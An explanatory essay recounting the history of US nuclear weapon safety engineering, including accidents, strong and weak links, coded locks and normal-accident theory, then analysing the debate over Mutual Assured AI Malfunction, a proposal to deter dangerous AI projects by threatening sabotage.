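The two halves conflict even in a simple circuit. To take invented numbers, suppose that current must pass through a switch to fire a weapon, and that the switch closes by mistake in one accident out of 1,000 and fails to close in one proper firing out of 200. Adding a second, independent switch in line with the first cuts the chance that an accident closes both to one in a million, but it raises the failure rate in proper firings from 0.5% to about 1%, which means about five more duds in an arsenal of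 1,000. The second switch seems worth adding, but its benefit is harder to observe than its drawback, because tests reveal duds and not the explosions that the switch prevented.

Safety switches and locks against unauthorised use also have conflicting timing requirements. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) draws on three decades of work at Sandia, which designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, whereas a lock should release soon after the order arrives, so that the force is ready.

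The Air Force put a new bomb, the B61-5, on ageing F-4 fighters assigned to NATO. One of the bomb's two safety devices needed a coded signal that the F-4 could not send in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send the signal when they entered the unlocking code, as late as practicable. The Air Force instead bypassed the device when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert with one of the two safety devices out of action.

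### Accidents with sealed bombs

Early American bombs were fairly easy to keep safe, because the crew could carry the nuclear core separately and insert it in flight. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed designs that needed no assembly. These were quicker to use, but the weapon was now complete in any crash or fire.

In an implosion weapon, conventional explosive surrounds a plutonium core and must go off almost simultaneously on all sides to squeeze it evenly. A bullet or a fire would normally set off the explosive at a single point. The weapon is "one-point safe" if this lopsided blast causes no significant nuclear explosion. The Drell panel, three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell, set out the American standard in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). It allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a one-point detonation produces a nuclear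 yield greater than four pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. The design of the nuclear parts must ensure this without relying on a safety device.

One-point safety does not protect against a nuclear explosion if the bomb's electrical system fires all the detonators as designed. From the late 1950s, Sandia added sensors that kept the circuit open until they detected the motion expected in a real attack. People called the sensors "goofproofers", and a Sandia manager was bluntly told that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel. A more serious problem was that a bomb falling out of a broken aircraft moves much like one dropped on purpose.

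On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground, and the Air Force never recovered a piece containing uranium, even after digging 50 feet (15 m). The other came down by parachute with little damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), it had behaved as if someone were arming and firing it, and a single switch prevented an explosion 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later described that switch as a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch".

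Engineers had included the switch for this purpose, so in one sense the design worked. But an ordinary 28-volt current could close it, and an aircraft breaking up in mid-air is full of loose live wires. Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such an accident. The modification kits existed, but the Air Force had not yet installed them.

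The next year, crews at an overseas base unloaded four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft and found their safety switches in the armed position. An investigator took seven months to find the cause, a loose nut that had connected an unused radar-heating circuit to an arming line. The Defense Department did not count the incident as an accident.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. On 21 January 1968 a B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The explosive in its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing contaminated ice, snow and wreckage. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, which is direct evidence that one-point safety worked.

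The Air Force cut back its airborne alert after Palomares and ended it after Thule. By then, missiles had made the flights less important. A House Armed Services Committee panel reported in 1990 that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since the flights ended. Ending them probably did more for safety than any device of the period.

### Strong links and weak links

In 1968 Sandia set up a department under Stevens to find a better way to protect bombs in crashes and fires. When it tested heated circuit boards, the plastic insulation charred and began to conduct electricity, so current could take paths that were not on any circuit diagram. Since nobody could predict what a burning circuit would do, the engineers looked for a design that would stay safe however the circuit behaved.

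A safety design that Sandia developed by 1972 puts the parts needed for detonation inside an exclusion region, a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes only when it receives a "unique signal", a pattern of pulses that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. The other closes only when it senses motion that matches the weapon's proper flight path.

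A very hot fire could eventually defeat the strong links too, so the exclusion region also contains a weak link. This is a part, such as a capacitor, that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should destroy the weak link, and so disable the weapon, before it defeats the strong links. For this to work, the links have to heat up at about the same rate, so designers place them close together.

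These parts do not stop the conventional explosive from detonating and scattering plutonium. Insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off, reduces that danger. The panel's figures suggest that ordinary explosive can detonate on impact at about 160 km/h, compared with roughly 2,000 km/h for the insensitive kind. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

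In 1983 the Navy chose ordinary explosive for the W88, a warhead for its Trident II submarine missile. Using a safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight, making the warheads slightly weaker, or losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range. The Navy considered the safety benefit very small because it handled its missiles in isolated places. The panel was less sure, because the warheads sat around a rocket motor that could detonate, for instance if a crew dropped the missile while loading it.

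### Arguing for one in a million

American weapons had numerical safety limits before 1968, but the limits were ambiguous. A typical one allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation without specifying whether this applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that handled nuclear weapons matters for the Defense Department, pointed out that if it applied to each weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 would carry a total risk of about

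10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100

No official could have defended that figure in public. In March 1968 Walske issued new criteria for the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation before launch:

- in normal conditions, no more than one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon;
- in abnormal conditions, no more than one in a million per accident.

Normal conditions are those that the weapon must survive in full working order. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it may stop working but must not explode. The limit for normal conditions puts the total risk of an accidental explosion across 10,000 weapons at one in 100,000. The people involved chose that limit because they thought this total was politically acceptable, as nobody had measured such risks.

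Nobody could measure it afterwards either. To be 95% confident that fewer than one accident in a million leads to a detonation, engineers would need to observe about three million realistic accidents without one. Showing that a single part fails less than once in 1,000 accidents takes only about 3,000 trials. The House Armed Services Committee panel accepted that analysis and tests could justify a figure of one in 1,000 for a strong link. If two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

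1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

This is why the design has two strong links. The argument's weakness is that it assumes the links fail independently. If one crash in 10,000 tore open the barrier and let current flow around both links, the risk would be at least a hundred times the limit, however good the links were. Designers try to prevent such shared failures by making the two links respond to different things and by adding the weak link. The panel still concluded that it was physically impossible to confirm the one-in-a-million figure for every contingency.

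Stevens distrusted such figures altogether. He had seen contractors' analyses that put the chance of a detonation at around one in 100 billion, which no data could support. His department once used a computer to look for every way the wiring of an electric stove, a stand-in for an early weapon, could go wrong, and got far more possibilities than anyone could examine. He preferred to lay the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in a fire, and invite sceptics to prove him wrong.

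Some of that distrust was justified. In the late 1980s, faster computers let designers simulate accidents in three dimensions instead of two. The panel reported that the risk of accidental nuclear detonation was greater for some stockpiled warheads than designers had believed.

### Locks, pairs and screening

A bomb that is safe in a fire may still be easy for a thief or a rebellious officer to use. In December 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and were unhappy with how the United States controlled weapons assigned to its allies. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, knew of a coded switch that Sandia had invented for demolition charges. The switch used a coded signal because these charges don't fly or fall, so a motion sensor couldn't detect proper use. Agnew realised that the same switch could keep any weapon unusable until someone entered a code.

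In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy decided to buy locks known as permissive action links (PALs) for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

Many officers disliked permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Some studies at the time advised against them on the grounds that guards were sufficient, and the military services insisted on changing the original name, "prescribed action link". Stevens recalls extreme resentment of the civilians who had forced the locks on the services. The early batteries were also unreliable. A PAL protects only against people who don't have the code, and it gives no protection in a fire. Sandia kept the locks separate from the safety switches so that unlocking a weapon would not also remove its protection against accidents.

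The Navy kept PALs off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, mainly because a submarine might be unable to receive a code after an attack on the United States. In this instance of the always/never conflict, the Navy put "always" first. To prevent unauthorised launches, it relied on the need for several crew members to cooperate.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, a land-based nuclear missile, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the missiles' unlocking codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force said in 2014 that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Both statements could be true if the dials stood at zero while the lock was inactive, but the public evidence does not settle the matter.

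The Air Force was probably not defying Kennedy, although some versions of the story say it was. His 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands, and The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents, lists a Defense Department memorandum of August 1963 that put off the decision on PALs for Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready. If Blair was right, for more than a decade the main protection against an unauthorised launch was the people in the launch centres.

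Those people worked under the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people, each able to recognise a wrong act by the other, to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers had to turn keys that were too far apart for one person to reach both, and a launch normally needed a second crew elsewhere to do the same. Like the strong links, the rule depends on independence, so it fails if one person persuades the other to go along or a junior officer defers to a senior one.

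From 1962 the Defense Department also screened people who worked with nuclear weapons, under what it later called the Personnel Reliability Program. Supervisors and doctors watched for problems such as heavy drinking, drug use and mental illness. In the mid-1970s the programme removed about 5,000 people a year, roughly 4% of those in it. It evidently caught unfit people, but many of them had presumably been unfit for some time before anyone noticed.

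### Why the fixes took so long

Sandia put strong links and weak links into new weapons from 1977, but older ones got them much later. Robert Peurifoy, who took charge of weapon development there in 1973, concluded that bombs on alert aircraft were a serious risk and proposed refitting them. Two Sandia vice-presidents opposed the plan in February 1974, arguing that it would suggest Sandia had made mistakes and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway.

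That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a formal letter to the government. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon over ten years and replacing four others. Until that was done, he wanted the government to keep the weapons off alert unless national security absolutely required it.

Sandia supported the letter with a presentation that became known as the burned board briefing because it included charred circuit boards. The National Security Archive explains that a fire might set off a bomb's thermal battery and arm the bomb, and that the engineers worried most about bombers on constant runway alert. Two senior officials who saw the exhibit reacted angrily, and the government asked for detailed studies of each weapon. Sandia had given the briefing about 245 times by mid-1985. A presidential task group found it "distressing" that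 weapon modifications did not begin until 1984, although engineers had identified the technical means in 1973. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had the new electrical safety system and 25% had insensitive explosive.

The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that the Air Force kept on alert bombers. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, could scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In May 1990 Energy Department officials assured the Senate that all American nuclear weapons were safe, but the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this assurance. The *Washington Post* took up the story, and in June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, took the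 missile off alert. Publicity seems to have prompted this decision after sixteen years of internal warnings had failed to do so.

All three services resisted at some point. The Air Force was reluctant to take weapons off alert, the Navy wanted to keep its missiles' range, and the Army's own arsenal competed with Sandia for design work. The service that used a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed its safety and usually supplied most of their members. The House Armed Services Committee panel wanted independent "red teams" to look for faults in each design. It also wanted officials to have to show that a weapon was safe, instead of waiting for someone to show that it was dangerous.

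The end of the Cold War then removed much of the problem. A few years later, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, judged that the panel's concerns had mostly gone away, largely because the United States had retired older weapons.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next with little chance of stopping it. The loose nut that armed four bombs in 1962 is an example of complexity, because no safety reviewer would have thought to examine an unused heating circuit.

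An accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 shows the effect of tight coupling. As the journalist Eric Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* (2013), a technician working on a Titan II missile dropped a heavy socket, which fell about 70 feet (21 m) and pierced a fuel tank. Pressure in the tanks helped hold the missile up, so the leak weakened the structure and created a risk that the fuel and oxidiser would mix. More than eight hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead, whose design predated strong links, did not detonate.

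Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where small mistakes could easily kill people but rarely did. Their work became known as high-reliability theory, which attributes such safety records to leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, and constant training and learning from errors.

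In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared both theories with the history of American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow's. He especially doubted the value of backups, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact. The B-52 that crashed at Thule had been flying near an early-warning radar so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. If the crash had set off a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

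Stevens records other safeguards that created new dangers. In 1962 engineers found that the B27 bomb's safety depended on a small explosive switch that radio waves from friendly radar could set off. Troops in Europe had explosive charges for destroying nuclear weapons before an enemy could capture them. One-point safety had covered only a bomb on its own, but a 1960 Los Alamos study found that, for some designs, setting off the explosive in one bomb could affect the bombs beside it and raise the risk of a nuclear detonation.

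Backups can also make people careless. In 2004 Sagan pointed out that guards and inspectors may do less when they expect others to catch what they miss. Suppose an inspector working alone misses one error in ten. Three equally careful inspectors would together miss one in 1,000. But if each relies on the others and misses half of all errors, together they miss one in eight, which is more than the single inspector would miss.

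In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads on to a B-52 and flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles between storage and take-off. The navigator inspected only the wing whose missiles had dummy warheads. Nobody knew that the live warheads were missing for about 36 hours.

High-reliability theorists can point to cases where the system worked as they expect. The weapons laboratories took the B27 out of service as soon as they found the fault. They also stopped production of another warhead at only about five units, after tests showed that its circuit boards could char. In 1990 the government quickly modified nuclear artillery shells after a safety concern emerged. But these theorists also expect leaders to put safety first, and official policy required only "maximum safety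 consistent with operational requirements". Secrecy also made it harder to learn from accidents. Forty years after the Goldsboro crash, Stevens still could not discuss it in the unclassified version of his history.

The record fits Perrow and Sagan better on how accidents begin. It gives less support to Perrow's view that such systems cannot be made safe, which led him to call for abandoning nuclear weapons. When engineers could not predict how a burning circuit would behave, they replaced it with a simpler arrangement they could understand. Ending the airborne alert removed a whole class of accidents. Perrow's theory implies that anyone who keeps the weapons should make such changes, because each made the system less complex or less tightly coupled.

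No accident with an American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear yield. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written at the request of a congressional committee chairman in 1990, called this record "perfect". The Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a one-in-50 chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of no explosion in all 32 would still have been 52%. Several bombs in the early accidents had no nuclear core inside, which makes the record even weaker evidence of safety.

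The individual accidents are more informative than the total. The fires and crashes at Palomares and Thule tested one-point safety about as severely as any experiment could. No known accident has tested strong links in the same way, because the Air Force ended its airborne alert years before strong links came into use. At Goldsboro, the last barrier was a switch that 28 volts could close. The following year, a loose nut armed four other bombs.

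## The case for deterring dangerous AI projects by threat of sabotage

Locks and safety switches protect a country from accidents with its own nuclear weapons, but not from a rival's weapons. Likewise, a government that makes its own AI companies careful may still face a foreign project that is reckless or aims at dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states can deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

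The strategy has two parts besides MAIM. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND and a critic of the strategy, describes them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* as nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips and dangerous capabilities, above all to terrorists. Competitiveness means making sure other countries don't reach superintelligence first. Mazarr considers MAIM the linchpin of the strategy.

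### Why rivals might not stand by

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument in reply to critics. Other countries have reason to fear a project to build superhuman AI whether it succeeds or fails. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even become able to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such an AI only for peaceful purposes would do little to reassure Russia. If the Americans lost control of their AI, Russia and America's allies would also be in danger.

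The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become decisive before anyone caught up. Such a recursion was speculative in early 2025, but the July 2026 warning from leading technologists suggests it may be close.

Rivals could also sabotage the AI projects they fear, because these projects are easy to attack. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few weak points. Protecting all this would take years and slow the developer down.

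Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks against it, so a basic form of MAIM needs no treaty. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that presents the idea to general readers, predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime" as governments recognise the danger. It also recommends that governments make the standoff more stable. The recommendation does not follow from the prediction, since someone could expect sabotage and still want to prevent it.

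### From espionage to missiles

Under MAIM, a state first spies on its rival to learn how far its AI projects have advanced. If a project looks threatening, the state can covertly degrade its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and then physically attack the buildings or their power supply. The last step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker show resolve before risking a war.

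In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney extends the ladder to the assassination of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a continent. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one below it.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to keep this from escalating. Governments should tell each other which AI activities they consider intolerable and how they would respond, and keep revising these red lines in talks. They should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. They should also allow some transparency, for example by verifying where chips are or letting AI systems help inspect data centres, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think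 few governments would accept such checks without strong pressure, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide it.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name invites comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the threats work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Retaliate after an attack | Stop a project before it succeeds |
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival sees as an imminent danger |
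| What must stay vulnerable | Each country's cities | Each country's AI projects |
| Main form of deterrence | Punishment | Denial, with punishment as a last resort |
| Goal | Prevent nuclear war indefinitely | Hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states have a more stable arrangement |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and the victim's own weapons will very probably survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons rarely escape their owners' control, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM fails or may fail on each of the seven.

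Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions matter only for retaliation. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which were meant to prevent a weapon rather than retaliate for its use.

That comparison is fair, but it makes the nuclear record less reassuring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists other cases of sabotage, including Allied attacks on Germany's wartime atomic programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Neither Iran nor wartime Germany could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea has built them despite the sabotage. The closest Cold War case is probably China's nuclear weapons programme. The United States considered attacking it before China's first nuclear test in 1964, when China could not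 retaliate with nuclear weapons, but decided against it. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China already had some nuclear weapons, and also decided against it.

Because frontier projects are already running, MAIM also requires compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

### The sabotage calculation

Let G be the prize for winning the race, L the loss to a racing state if a rival sabotages its project, and s the chance that the sabotage succeeds. If holding back is worth 0, racing is worth (1 − s) × G − s × L. The threat of sabotage deters when

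s > G / (G + L)

If G is 100 and L is 10, the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 91%. If L is 100, it need only exceed 50%. An L of 10 might represent wrecked equipment and lost time. Raising L to 100 would probably require punitive attacks on things unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to start a war.

This explains the objection that the threat fails to deter when the prize is very large. If G is 1,000 and L is still 10, sabotage has to succeed 99% of the time. MAD never needed such reliability, and in the earlier nuclear example a 1% chance of retaliation was enough.

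In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage could be this reliable. Developers watch training closely, so they may notice interference and can return to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed development.

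Threatening to delay a project deters a state much less than threatening to make it fail. Suppose the racing state would lose 10 from a successful attack but keep a 30% chance of later winning a prize worth 100. It would then expect to gain 20 even if sabotage were certain, so the threat of such an attack could not deter it. The saboteur may still find the delay worthwhile if it uses the time to catch up or negotiate.

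Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, raised another problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that halts its own AI programme to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have cost it. If H is the cost of holding back, the condition becomes

s > (G + H) / (G + L)

When H equals L, the right-hand side is 100%, so even certain sabotage would leave the state no worse off for having raced. If the state expects a rival to dominate it unless it races, H could be 100 while L is 10. Deterring the state would then require a chance of successful sabotage above 182%, which is impossible.

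The threat therefore works only if the threatened side can tolerate holding back, which depends on whether its rival holds back too. This is Schelling's point that a threat must come with a promise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, and Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own. If mutual restraint brought H back to 0, the requirement would return to 91%. That is still demanding, though MIRI notes that cautious leaders may give up a gamble that looks favourable on average.

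Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals threatened sabotage in response to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the state would have a reason to use safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused every demand for transparency, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions before they did anything drastic. These are real benefits, but slowing a race and learning about it achieves less than deterring states from bidding for dominance, which was the original claim.

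### When both sides share the catastrophe

The calculation so far leaves out loss of control. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026), argues that once a race is under way, a greater danger of catastrophe does not make racing less attractive or help MAIM, because a state suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that deploying a very advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 500, and that the first to deploy otherwise gains 100. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, while letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −50, a difference of 90. If the loss from a disaster is 5,000 instead, the two values fall to −410 and −500, but the difference is still 90. Each state then deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects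 a larger loss if it waits. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region" and finds that they become more common as the potential disaster grows.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. If the first state could reliably stop the rival, waiting would be worth 0, and the state would have no reason to take a gamble worth −410. Reliable sabotage could therefore remove the incentive to race that Tan describes, but unreliable sabotage would leave much of it in place. Tan recommends making developers liable for disasters and dividing the prize. In the example, splitting the gains equally would remove any advantage from going first.

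Other models are less bleak. Tan describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two states choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. Mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds four situations, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leading state is. When the expected catastrophe is bad enough, neither state gains from racing, so both pause. When they fear the rival's advantage more than the catastrophe, both race, even if they expect the race to end in ruin. In the third situation, the leader would pause but the laggard would keep racing. In the fourth, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.

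A threat of sabotage seems most useful in this last case, since it reduces what a state can expect to gain by cheating. It is probably least useful in an outright race, where the states would need it most. Nobody knows which situation the United States and China are in, and their leaders may disagree about it.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The three RAND researchers also doubted the threat was believable. In Mazarr's summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

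Wildeford and Delaney add that a country threatened with sabotage could deter it by threatening to retaliate. The 2018 American nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader might then risk American dominance rather than sabotage an American AI project and risk nuclear war.

A version of the deterrence condition also applies to the saboteur, which must weigh the harm it might prevent against the risk of war. If a rival's success would do it 100 units of harm, an attack has an even chance of preventing this, and a war would do it 1,000 units of harm, then attacking makes sense only if the chance of war is below 5%. If the rival's success would do 500 units of harm, that threshold rises to 25%. Higher stakes therefore give one state more reason to race but also make the other's threat more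 believable, which is the strongest point in favour of MAIM's credibility. However, the threat is then most believable when both sides are most willing to risk war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will see the stakes in time. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training an AI model is now a normal activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is far outside accepted behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms change with strategic conditions, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the real aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. But a government leading the race would probably describe its own project as self-defence too, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

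The threat must also influence private companies, which build most frontier AI. MIRI suggests that a government might let its companies go ahead because it fears any intervention would ruin its chance of winning. The saboteur would have to persuade that government to restrain companies it does not run.

### Where the red line would be

AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which either happens or doesn't. A state can therefore advance in small steps, none of which quite justifies an attack, like the child in Schelling's example who wades into the water little by little. The main example of a red line in the MAIM proposal is a recursion carried out by thousands of AI systems. MIRI considers this dangerously late, because a recursion might finish before a rival could identify it and respond. Setting the line earlier, at particular abilities, would also be hard, because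 developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do and can make it more capable after training.

MIRI also criticizes the plan as circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win transparency, but they need transparency to know when a rival has crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan allows for.

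Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has taken down the American power grid, even though the threshold is unclear. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also influence people, despite the imprecision of the word. If a government misunderstands the warnings, an early, limited act of sabotage can show that government it has gone too far.

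Vagueness can deter, but the power grid is a weak example because rivals may have had little to gain from attacking it in peacetime, and a blackout is obvious. The paper itself concedes that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague. Small attacks also can't serve as messages if the victim mistakes them for ordinary faults or can't tell what they were meant to stop.

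MIRI would set the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Factories and buildings are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But this would prevent advanced AI development altogether, so states would have to give up or postpone many of its benefits.

### Reasons to strike early

The RAND critics' most serious objection was that MAIM could make war more likely. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would watch the other's research almost to the point of paranoia for a moment of danger that nobody could define.

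The pressure to act early depends heavily on whether sabotage will still be possible later. Suppose a state thinks a rival's AI project has a chance p of being dangerous, and can find out for certain by waiting a year. A dangerous project would do the state 100 units of harm, and carrying out an attack would do it 20. If an attack has a 60% chance of working now or later, the state should always wait, because it loses nothing by finding out first. But if the rival's growing defences will cut that chance to 30% next year, attacking now reduces the state's expected harm by a net 60p − 20, while waiting reduces it by only 10p. The state should then attack whenever p is above 40%, even though the project may well be harmless.

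This is why proponents of MAIM want AI projects to remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that if companies became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause early or mistaken attacks. They argue that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' models. In their view, agreed warnings and inspections would make such attacks less likely than a race without rules.

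Fear of a rival's AI doesn't depend on a doctrine, but a doctrine can affect how governments act on that fear. For instance, it can lead them to prepare attacks that the other side then discovers. The critics' worry seems justified if the threats come before the warnings and inspections.

Mazarr also questions whether there will be any decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he expects discoveries to take years to become military advantages. Neither Washington nor Beijing, he writes, seems to see a sudden strategic defeat approaching. If he is right, states have less reason to attack, but there is also less for MAIM to deter. His argument is weaker if automated research speeds up progress as much as MAIM's proponents expect.

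Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to emerge. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

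These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Even so, the guesses imply that MAIM is far from being a likely default. He adds that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make such a war more likely.

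### Variants and rival proposals

Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which countries keep AI weak by threatening to interfere with each other's projects. Its stability depends on how well countries can monitor each other's projects, how easily they can sabotage them, and how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level (the breakout time). If breakout takes three months, for example, rivals must detect and stop it in less than three months.

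Countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as they scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete AI systems able to automate research, and the deletion would be hard to verify. Barnett and Scher question whether repeated sabotage would work, because the victim may learn to block each method after it is used. They rate the scenario's risk of war as high, of loss of control as medium and of misuse as low. Even if neither side sought dominance, companies could build an unsafe AI for profit.

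They also point out that MAIM would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. MAIM therefore conflicts with the nonproliferation part of its authors' own strategy. For people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

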